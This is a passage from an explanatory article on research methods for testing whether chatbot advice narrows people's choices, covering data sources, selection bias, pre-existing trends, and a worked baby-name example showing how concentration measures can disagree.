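| Restaurant bookings | Exact times, which suit studies of outages | Completed bookings hide people who found no table |
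| Prescriptions | Treatments for the same illness, and sometimes the results | New guidelines and cheaper drugs also change choices |
| Baby names | Millions of choices with no prices or shortages | Public lists may leave out the rarest names |

These records rarely show who asked a chatbot. Researchers could ask people for permission to link their chat histories to their choices, but those who agree may be unusual. Comparing users with non-users is also misleading, because someone who asks ChatGPT about investing may already favour shares. Even when people's purchases closely match a chatbot's advice, this doesn't prove that the advice influenced them. In an article from CUHK Business School, Professor Wu warns that AI tools echo existing market sentiment, so a chatbot may recommend a share because people are already buying it.

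The available options may also change during a study. If AI helps firms create new products, as Lam found, purchases could become more varied even if chatbots lead buyers to choose from fewer of the existing ones. Researchers can separate these effects by also measuring variety among the products that were on sale throughout the study.

Trends that began before chatbots can look like an effect of chatbots or hide a real one. If the variance of pension choices was already falling by 3 percent a year, it would fall by 14 percent over five years even if chatbots had no effect. A test therefore needs several years of earlier data and a comparison group with the same trend.

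Different measures can also give different answers. Suppose that among 1,000 babies, 50 have the most popular name and the other 950 all have unique names. Fifty parents then ask a chatbot for something unusual and choose the same rare name. Ten of them would otherwise have picked the popular name and 40 would have picked unique ones. The rare name is now the most popular, but the top name's share is still 5 percent, so a study that tracks only this share would show no change. Yet the HHI, a measure of concentration, rises by 45 percent, and the number of different names falls from 951 to 912. Researchers need to choose their main measure before they see the results, and also report the others.
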